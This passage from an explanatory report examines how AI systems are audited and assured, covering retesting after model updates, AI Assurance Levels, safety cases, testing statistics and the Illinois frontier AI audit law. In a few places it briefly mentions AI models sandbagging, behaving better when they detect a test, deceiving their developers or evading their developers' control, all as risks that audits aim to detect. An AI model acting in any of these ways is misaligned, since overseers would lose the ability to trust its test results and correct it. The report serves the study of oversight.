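Another test gave the opposite result for UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical's training consistently improved safety, while three other medical models became less safe. The two studies used questions about different situations, which may explain the disagreement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the set of safety questions and with the program that marks the answers. Some fine-tuned models replied with incoherent text, which automated markers could not judge reliably.

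Most of this evidence concerns small models and harmful requests. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a model worse at summarising patients' notes, which is presumably what the supplier is trying to improve. It still means that an audit of the original model is weak evidence about the safety of the fine-tuned one. *SafeTune* recommends testing every version that someone intends to use.

### What can anyone guarantee about the next version?

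Testing each version takes time, so researchers have looked for assurances that cover updates in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes "recipe cards" for fine-tuned models. A recipe is everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the original model, the data and the software. Chance affects the order of the training examples, for example, so the same recipe can produce a good model in one run and a useless one in another.

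Choi and colleagues used 36 recipes to train programs to detect false answers, and ran each recipe 59 times. They counted a run as a failure if its accuracy was below 70%. One recipe averaged 88% accuracy, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, some doing little better than chance. If a supplier had published only the average or the best result, a customer would not have known that about one run in five failed.

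A recipe card gives the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in *n* runs, the limit at 90% confidence is

1 − 0.1^(1/*n*)

which is about 37% for five runs, 10% for 22 runs and 3.8% for 59 runs. The developer has to choose the passing score, the acceptable failure rate and the number of runs before it starts, and count every run, including the ones it throws away. Choi and colleagues looked at the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found none that reported how often training failed.

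The guarantee covers only one score on one set of test questions, for new runs of the same recipe. New training data makes a new recipe. One recipe never failed in 59 runs on its original task, but when Choi and colleagues used the same procedure on conversations, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. Even with a good card, each version still needs testing, because if the true failure rate were 3.8% and a supplier retrained the model 12 times, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one failure. An outsider also can't be sure that the supplier counted every failed run.

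A more direct approach is to test the old and new versions on the same cases, but the comparison can mislead even when the auditor has good data. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used simulations to study audits that test whether an update narrowed the gap in error rates between two groups. Even if the old model treats both groups equally, a sample will usually show some gap by chance, so the old model looks less fair than it is and the update looks better by comparison. In one example, the update created a gap of 5 percentage points, but the audits would on average have reported an increase of only about 3. Averaging over more periods made the estimate steadier but no more accurate.

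In another simulation, Ceross and Zhu analysed the same 2,000 audits with two established methods for calculating a margin of error. One method gave a definite conclusion in 81 audits, three of them wrong. The other gave one in 419 audits, 43 of them wrong, including 13 that reported an improvement from the update when there was none. A customer who prefers an auditor that gives more definite answers may therefore get more wrong answers.

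These simulations used much simpler models than the hospital's, so the error rates won't carry over, but some of the advice should. Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding before the test how large a change must be to matter, and reporting results for each group separately, because a gap can also narrow when the better-treated group starts to do worse. A method with valid 95% intervals is wrong in at most 5% of all such audits, though it may be wrong in a larger share of those that reach a definite conclusion.

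The strongest guarantee comes from a mathematical proof. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate how far a model's weights can move before its performance on an earlier task might fall below a chosen level. They give each weight a range, work out the worst performance that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce, and widen the ranges as far as they can while keeping that performance acceptable. Whoever updates the model can then train it on any data with any method, provided they move any weight that ends up outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

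In symbols, if *T* is the set of permitted weights, the method aims to ensure that

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*

where θ′ is a possible new set of weights, φ measures the error on a case *x* with correct answer *y*, E is the average over all such cases, and δ is the highest acceptable average error. Since nobody can test every possible case, the developer has to leave a margin. With 1,000 independent test cases, the formula requires the worst measured error rate to be about 3.9 percentage points below the limit for 95% confidence.

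The method is still far from certifying a whole language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and on a single layer added to the fixed output of larger models. In deep networks, the worst-case calculation becomes so conservative that it may leave the early layers almost no room to change. Their experiments certified only accuracy on the original task. If the hospital's supplier could use this method, it might prove that an update would not make the summaries of the old test records much worse. The proof would not cover a new prompt, a new kind of patient or a danger missing from the test.

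### When the rules require another look

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system matters legally if it is a "substantial modification." Choi and colleagues explain that retraining counts as one only if the company did not foresee or plan it in its original assessment. This saves companies from repeating the assessment after every routine update, but a planned update can still go wrong, as the failed runs in Choi and colleagues' experiment show. A different firm that substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's legal duties. Facchini found no rule in the Act on how much notice a developer must give before changing a model inside someone else's high-risk system.

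The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device at the same time as the device itself. The plan sets out which changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If a change follows the plan, the maker can introduce it without applying again. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the maker record any change that fails its tests and not introduce it.

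This approach seems better for the hospital's software, because it requires a test result as well as a plan. But it works only if the maker can hold back a change until the tests are finished. A firm that rents its model from a developer may not be able to do that, because the developer could change the model before the firm has tested anything.

Other proposals would require a new audit after particular events. Facchini suggests retirement notices and announcements that a name will refer to a new model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds changes in how people use the system, failures in use and newly discovered methods of attack. A new method of attack can make an audit out of date even when the system hasn't changed. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to become invalid automatically when one of them changes.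 They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count.

Triggers don't work for changes that nobody announces, so a fixed schedule is still useful as a backstop. New York's hiring audits rely on a schedule alone, and the one-year gap between them is long. Suppose that important, unannounced changes happen at random, twice a year on average, and that each one makes the last audit worthless. The table shows how often the hospital would be using a system that the latest audit no longer described, and the average risk of a serious flaw, using the earlier figures of 4.5% after a clean audit and 10% without one.

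| Time between audits | Share of time the audit is out of date | Average risk of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 57% | 7.6% |
| Three months | 21% | 5.7% |
| One month | 8% | 4.9% |

Nobody knows how often such changes occur, and an update usually keeps some of what was good about the old version, so these figures may be too pessimistic. A full audit every month would cost far too much, but a short test that detects the most important changes might provide much of the benefit at a small fraction of the price.

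### What the hospital can do

The hospital should start by asking its supplier to use a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a general name that the developer can point to a different version. This prevents some changes and makes others easier to notice, though the results for GPT-4.1 show that fixing the version isn't enough. A supplier that runs an open model on its own computers can control all of these changes, but it also has to maintain and secure those computers and decide when the model needs an update.

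The supplier should also keep a log that records, for each summary, the model it asked for, the model that the service named in its response, the date, the full prompt, the settings, and the version of every filter and search tool. In Facchini's study, a change in the wording could not explain the new results, because Facchini had saved the exact prompts from 2025. But nobody can now find out what caused those results, because no one recorded which model answered.

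Then the hospital needs to retest, both on a schedule and whenever it learns of a change. Suppose the audited software left something important out of 1% of summaries, and doctors check 500 new summaries each quarter. If the rate hasn't changed, they should find about five serious omissions. If the hospital investigates whenever they find ten or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 3%, the hospital will notice in a given quarter about 93% of the time. Since a random sample can easily miss rare errors, the hospital should also retest a set of difficult cases, such as patients with several allergies or contradictory notes.

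It also helps to run some of the same records through the old and new versions. Both might make ten serious errors in 1,000 summaries, but in different places, and doctors who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong could miss the new errors. The hospital can make this comparison safely by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, without showing the new summaries to the doctors who treat the patients.

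All of this has to fit into the notice the developer gives. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4.1 three months, and Together AI promises as little as three days before it redirects a model name to another model. Before the hospital starts to depend on the software, it should know how long a retest takes and what its doctors will do if the new version fails.

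## How much evidence is enough: AI Assurance Levels and other proposed standards

Brundage and colleagues want every audit of a leading AI developer to carry an AI Assurance Level (AAL), a grade from AAL-1 to AAL-4 that shows how much confidence its conclusions deserve. An auditor who has tested a system for three weeks and one who has spent three years inside the company might both report that they found no serious problem. Their reports may look alike, even though readers should trust the three-year audit much more.

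An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes the audit, not the system. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a customer would be badly mistaken to take AAL-3 to mean "safer than AAL-1".

### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
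| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the 2027 dates assume that large investments begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system through the developer's programming interface. The auditor can try several versions, read the model's written reasoning and next-word probabilities, switch safety filters on and off, and see a few internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. This can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between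 a company's policies and its documents. It will probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and it can't detect deliberate concealment, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The conclusion in the earlier example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks, is an AAL-1 conclusion.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word. The auditor gets grey-box access to the key systems, along with samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and accounts of past incidents and decisions. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging, interviews staff in several departments, and checks statistically that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor might conclude that the test results are reproducible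 and that the company followed its own release rules for this product. Such an audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it can miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in anything the auditor didn't sample.

AAL-3 gives a lead auditor access to the whole company for years, with help from specialists. They have white-box access to every model, can examine any decision or process, and review major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring looks for changes in the models and for undisclosed training. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The auditor could then say that the company's computing records rule out any hidden training run above an agreed size. The audit should uncover most concealment, but the auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment is trustworthy.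 Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is for readers who think the company may be actively cheating. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, hardware signs records of what it ran, technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. The auditor might confirm that a company had kept to limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The audit should miss only cheating that relies on completely new tricks or on unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. The design resembles arms control more than accounting because one possible use is to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

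Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for any developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Their recommendations don't cover companies that only build products on someone else's model, so the hospital's supplier would need a separate audit. They think such an audit is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined the underlying model.

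Brundage and colleagues list what an audit at each level can detect, but nobody has tested how often an AAL-2 auditor does detect it. If that rate is low, a clean report means little to the hospital, and the definition of AAL-2 doesn't rule that out. A grade is therefore evidence of the auditors' effort and access, but not of their detection rate. Games in which auditors search for planted flaws could show how well auditors at each level perform. Brundage and colleagues, who call the levels preliminary sketches, suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would help, though auditors with the same blind spots would also agree.

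### Auditing the best-behaved system

An audit can be right about everything the auditor examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it were the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines the company's most visible or best-behaved system. The developer might also have research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with far more permissions than the public product. Suppose a company runs ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one has a serious flaw is 65%. With the error rates assumed in the hospital example, a clean audit of the most visible system reduces that system's risk from 10% to 4.5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten has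 a serious flaw only falls to 63%.

"Configuration drift" occurs when the set-up in use differs from the one audited, either from the start or after a later change, such as the company relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to another model.

Safe components can also make an unsafe product. Suppose the hospital's summariser sometimes leaves the allergy field blank when it is unsure, and a prescribing tool reads a blank field as "no allergies". Both tools might pass their own tests, yet together they could kill a patient. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, including an inadequately reviewed change to the control software and a lack of pilot training in handling the resulting errors. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use,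 so testing the model alone can make a product seem more dangerous than it is.

Finally, a company might secure its public service but do a poor job of protecting its trade secrets, including the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

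Their remedy is to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, for example, it may have trained a model that it didn't mention. This seems right for risks such as theft or a dangerous internal model. It is less useful to the hospital, because an auditor could approve of the whole company without learning how often one product omits a patient's allergy. Examining everything may also be impossible, since someone could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry out the model's weights on a USB stick.

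### Was AAL-2 ready by mid-2026?

An AAL-2 audit is probably not yet available as a service that a developer could order. The forecast for AAL-2 depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that safety claims for AI still rested entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had selected. It proposed a new body to provide accreditation and funding, whereas the definition of AAL-2 assumes that accredited auditors already exist.

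Some engagements came close to AAL-2. METR's 2026 work inside AI companies, for example, had several of its features, including access to private data, interviews and months of effort. But no auditor appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2, and METR could do this work only where a company invited it. More companies have since promised to let evaluators in, and in response Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful.

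### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long used a simpler scale with two grades, neither of which is a guarantee. To give reasonable assurance, an accountant collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fairly presented. To give limited assurance, the accountant does less work, much of it asking questions and looking for odd figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a serious error.

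The wording of a report can therefore help show what level of assurance it offers. "We found no evidence that the system can help with cyberattacks" is worded as limited assurance, and its value depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. "We repeated the company's tests and got the same results" is a positive statement that a second auditor could check. The example conclusions for AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ in this way.

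The accountants' scale grades confidence in one stated claim, while the AALs combine confidence with how much of the company the auditor examined and how thoroughly the auditor guarded against deception. The AALs suit a government worried about a whole company, but a buyer may find the older scale clearer. If the hospital wants to know whether its software loses allergy records, reasonable assurance on that one claim is more useful than an AAL-2 audit that never tested it.

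*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing company BABL AI, argues for adapting the accountants' international standard, ISAE 3000, instead of inventing a new framework. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the system, the party that measures it, the client and the intended users, which helps when one organisation has several of these roles. As the title suggests, the missing part is the content, since the standard doesn't specify how many lost allergies are too many.

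It also lets the client choose a rather weak subject. BABL AI's example is checking whether an organisation has carried out a risk assessment. A supplier could honestly advertise reasonable assurance on that point even if the assessment was poor and nobody had tested the software.

### What testing alone can show

Suppose the auditor wants to show that the software rarely loses an allergy. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

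(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table shows how many tests this takes, and how long doctors would need to mark the results at ten minutes per summary.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Doctors' time |
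|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 500,000 hours |

Half a million hours is about 280 years of full-time work. If the auditor sees one failure, the number of tests needed for the last row rises to about 4.7 million. A system that only just meets the target, with a failure rate of one in a million, has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million tests, and so of not passing. A system ten times better than the target has about a 74% chance of passing.

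An AI marker would be much faster than doctors, but if it detects only half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many tests to support the same claim.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of AI often aren't. An auditor might reach three million tests by writing 1,000 patient records and generating 3,000 versions of each with different names and dates. If the software gets either all the versions of a record right or all of them wrong, the auditor has in effect run only 1,000 tests. The result then rules out only failure rates above three in 1,000, a limit 3,000 times higher than three million independent tests would give.

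The tests also may not represent real use. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have notes partly in another language, the software omits an allergy in 5% of those cases, and the auditor's records are all in English. The true failure rate is then at least one in 2,000, however many English records the software summarises perfectly. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it does in use. Finally, three million tests at one per second take 35 days, and if the developer changes the model in that time, the auditor would have to start again.

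A failure rate on random requests is a very poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't pick requests at random. They keep trying until something works, and then they may tell others. The number of hours a skilled team needed to defeat the safeguards would be a more informative figure for the auditor to report.

Testing is still useful for fairly common failures, for which 3,000 well-chosen records are good evidence and quite affordable. But no realistic number of tests can show that a disaster is a one-in-a-million event, so anyone who claims this needs an argument as well as test results.

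### A safety case and its weak point

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for some use. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Aviation and nuclear power have long used structured methods of this kind. Under the AI Assurance Levels (AAL) proposal, the company writes the safety case, an AAL-2 auditor verifies most or all of it, and an AAL-3 auditor directly verifies everything material.

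Suppose the hospital's supplier claims that, at most once in 100,000 summaries, a patient gets a prescription from a doctor who doesn't know about a recorded allergy. The safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software loses an allergy in at most 1 in 1,000 summaries | No losses in 3,000 new, randomly chosen records |
| An automatic check catches 90% of lost allergies | It caught 900 of 1,000 allergies that testers had deleted |
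| A pharmacist catches 90% of those that remain | Pharmacists caught 900 of the same 1,000 |

Multiplying the three rates gives 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. The supplier reached this figure with 4,000 test cases, while testing the whole process directly would have taken 300,000.

The weak point is the third claim. The supplier needs to show that pharmacists catch 90% of the allergies *that the check missed*, but the evidence is about deleted allergies in general. Perhaps the check and the pharmacists both rely on the allergy field in the patient's record, and both miss allergies that appear only in a scanned letter. If the same 100 deletions got past both, the test results in the table would be the same, but the pharmacists would add no protection and the real figure would be one in 10,000. In a hospital that produces 300,000 summaries a year, that would put up to 30 patients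 at risk instead of three.

An auditor could easily test this by looking up how the pharmacists did on the 100 deletions that the check missed. The main advantage of a safety case is that it sets out the reasoning in enough detail for a critic to find the bad step, whereas a report that says only "we tested the software thoroughly" contains no reasoning to check.

Other faults are harder to see. Testers may delete different allergies from the ones the software loses. The case also covers only lost allergies, so it omits the risk that the software invents a dose. The supplier wrote the case and wants to sell the product, and an auditor who checks each line might never ask what is missing. Brundage and colleagues would like researchers to develop safety cases for whole companies. These would need many more steps, and it isn't obvious what evidence could support some of the steps for risks such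 as a model that deceives its developer.

### Who counts as an auditor?

Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards, but they include it because it still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. That reason supports doing the work more than it supports calling it an audit, since customers who hear that a system has been "audited" may expect much more than three weeks of testing.

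The research literature has the same problem. For their 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened more than 4,000 documents and found 58 on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. More than half of these did not specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents proposed measuring 33 qualities. Some measured a model's accuracy and treated it as the accuracy of the whole system. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. However, nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one, and the searches date from November 2024, so the review doesn't show how commercial auditors work today.

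Several critics doubt that better definitions will be enough. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that every recognised assurance profession grew out of long experience, usually after crises, rather than being designed on paper. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has warned about badly designed assessment, says that outside testing alone won't make the most capable models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The Gujarat experiment supports her view, because honest audits there seem to have led factories to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to act.

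Brundage and colleagues propose partial answers. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, have a separate auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and revoke the accreditation of auditors who do bad work. They also want companies to run early trials of the higher levels, which would provide some of the experience Fathom thinks is necessary. Until the oversight body exists, an auditor can claim an AAL without anyone checking the claim.

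Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's funders. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans pilot audits but doesn't aim to become an auditor. The developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal work, to use "where appropriate", which a company could satisfy without ever reaching AAL-1.

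Kim and colleagues built a kit for assessing ordinary AI systems, which is closer to what the hospital's supplier needs. It includes interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, a table of who is responsible for what, and a scoring guide for each stage of a system's life. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They found problems specific to each system. But two trials by the kit's own designers are early evidence, and they do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

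### Labels that buyers can compare

Few customers will read a safety case. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) instead propose certification labels with several tiers, so that buyers can rank products at a glance. They worry that careful companies currently go unrewarded because buyers can't tell careful work from good marketing. In one survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture capital investors agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

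Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing laws, standards, tests and labels. None combined basic governance rules, limits on risk, independent proof of benefit and a tiered label. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gave consumers a recognised mark.

Their models come from other industries. The LEED label for green buildings has four grades, and a building can earn one without doing well on every measure. SOC 2, a standard for how companies protect customers' data, was voluntary but became almost compulsory once large buyers demanded it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the higher grades of an AI label to require evidence that a product does some good as well as little harm. For the hospital's software, that could mean evidence that it saves doctors time or helps them make fewer mistakes.

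They also respond to the complaint that companies lack the necessary data, saying that leading developers already produce test results, incident records and monitoring logs, which an independent body could standardise and check. They answer the objection that this is a job for the law by saying that a label can work while legislation catches up. They admit that a label will achieve little if buyers care only about price, and want purchasing rules, insurers and investors to take the label into account.

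Labels could help a hospital that has to choose among 30 products. But partial credit is riskier when a label covers safety. A building with excellent insulation and mediocre plumbing may deserve a silver grade, but excellent documentation doesn't protect a patient whose allergy an AI product leaves out. A product should therefore have to meet a minimum standard on each serious risk before it can earn any points. The label should also have an expiry date and name the use it covers. Without a named use, buyers will compare products that auditors examined for different purposes. Three grades also can't show how thoroughly an auditor searched for problems, so the label should state the level of assurance separately from the product's score.

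### What an audit report must state

Brundage and colleagues want every report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with as much documentation as confidentiality allows. They also want auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and state the conditions under which a finding stops being valid. The table adds the auditor's record of finding planted flaws and shows what the hospital might hope to read.

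| What the report should state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The system, use and harms examined | Version 4.2 with its filter, on adult wards; lost allergies and wrong doses |
| What the auditor left out, and why | Children's records, for lack of data; the model's training data, because the developer refused access |
| Level of assurance, and what the auditor took on trust | Limited; the auditor did not check the supplier's account of past incidents |
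| Conclusion and reservations | Lost allergies in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries; less certain for handwritten notes |
| Evidence and reasoning | 3,000 new records, each marked by two doctors |
| The auditor's record | Found 17 of 20 flaws that another team had planted in similar software |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could cut the text | The supplier did all three, and removed two paragraphs about the filter |
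| When the finding expires | After six months, or when the model, prompt or filter changes |
| Recommendations | Test notes in other languages before using the software for those patients |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the reason for each exclusion, because some exclusions give the reader a reason to suspect the developer. "We did not test children's records" and "the developer would not let us see the training data" both leave a gap, but only the second describes a refusal by the developer.

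Auditors can make their conclusions more credible by publishing the questions, measures and passing scores before they see any results. The supplier should be able to correct factual errors in a draft. The final record should include the supplier's objections and the auditor's answers, so that readers can see whether its pressure changed the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary with a signed statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The full report should contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The hospital would normally see only the summary, but it has some bargaining power before it signs a contract and could make the sale conditional on reading the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

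## The Illinois audit law and its alternatives

A hospital can bargain with its supplier for a fuller audit report, but it can't make a large AI developer undergo an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, is the first US state law to require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028. California and New York had already passed similar safety laws, but without an audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

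### Who is covered, and for what

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The small firm that sells the hospital its software is therefore exempt, although the developer of the underlying model may not be. A company that built an equally capable model while staying below the computing threshold would also be exempt.

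The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
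- evaded the control of its developer or user

If 60 patients died because the hospital's software left out their allergies, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law, because the model would have done none of these things. The hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from a clean Illinois audit about the risk that worries it most.

### What the auditor does

Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that its own staff use. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It must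 not make materially false statements about any of this.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties. The audit report must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

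The Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance with "this Section", which contains the duties just described. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could leave them out. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. This is an advance on METR's position in 2026, when every company could have refused. But the law doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or test a model, and a developer could argue that "materials" doesn't include interviews with staff.

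The developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make theft less likely, but without notes the auditor will struggle to defend a conclusion later, and a second auditor will struggle to check it.

To keep the audit independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although there are not yet any agreed standards for frontier AI.

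Under the Illinois law, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat's ordinary system. The law also lacks Gujarat's time limits and threat of decertification.

### Fines

Only the state attorney general can sue under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, hiding a serious incident or breaking its own framework.

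These fines are small for the companies involved. Even the smallest company the law covers takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit, their second-lowest grade, would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in fines. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent, especially for a company that wants hospitals and governments as customers.

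### After a clean audit

Suppose an auditor reports in 2028 that a developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The public would learn that the developer has a framework covering the required topics and has broadly followed it, and could read how the auditor reached that conclusion. These documents wouldn't show whether the framework is good or how likely the auditor was to notice a breach.

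The developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This is better than the terms of some of METR's engagements, because readers will usually know that something is missing. But the law doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions. The auditor has seen the full text but doesn't have to say whether the public version represents it fairly.

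State officials would learn little more from the audit. The developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency the same redacted copy, and if they ask for the report, the law gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by these officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the law doesn't say how. Perhaps the attorney general could get one during a lawsuit, but a regulator would want to read it before deciding whether to sue.

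Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks that the public may never see, but the developer writes them. So the regulator knows more than the public mainly because of what the developer tells it, and only slightly because of the auditor.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows the law and its own rules. An adequacy audit checks whether the developer's rules and the safeguards behind them are good enough.

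Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that gives useful help in more than 10% of attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon. Its latest model gives such help in 9% of attempts. The developer releases it and passes the compliance audit. An adequacy auditor would ask why the limit is 10%, whether the testers tried hard enough, and what happens when someone makes 50 attempts.

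Developers with weak frameworks can be more likely to pass a compliance audit than those with adequate ones, because vague promises are easier to keep. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have adequate frameworks and 50 have weak ones. If 35 of the first group and 45 of the second follow their frameworks, and the auditor never makes a mistake, then 80 developers pass, and 35 of those have adequate frameworks. In this example, a clean report lowers the probability that a developer's framework is adequate from 50% to about 44%.

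A company needs to have an adequate framework and follow it, and in this example the audit still raises the chance of both from 35% to 44%. Readers with enough time and expertise, such as researchers and journalists, can improve on that estimate by studying the framework, which the company must publish. But they may have to judge a limit without seeing the redacted reasons for it.

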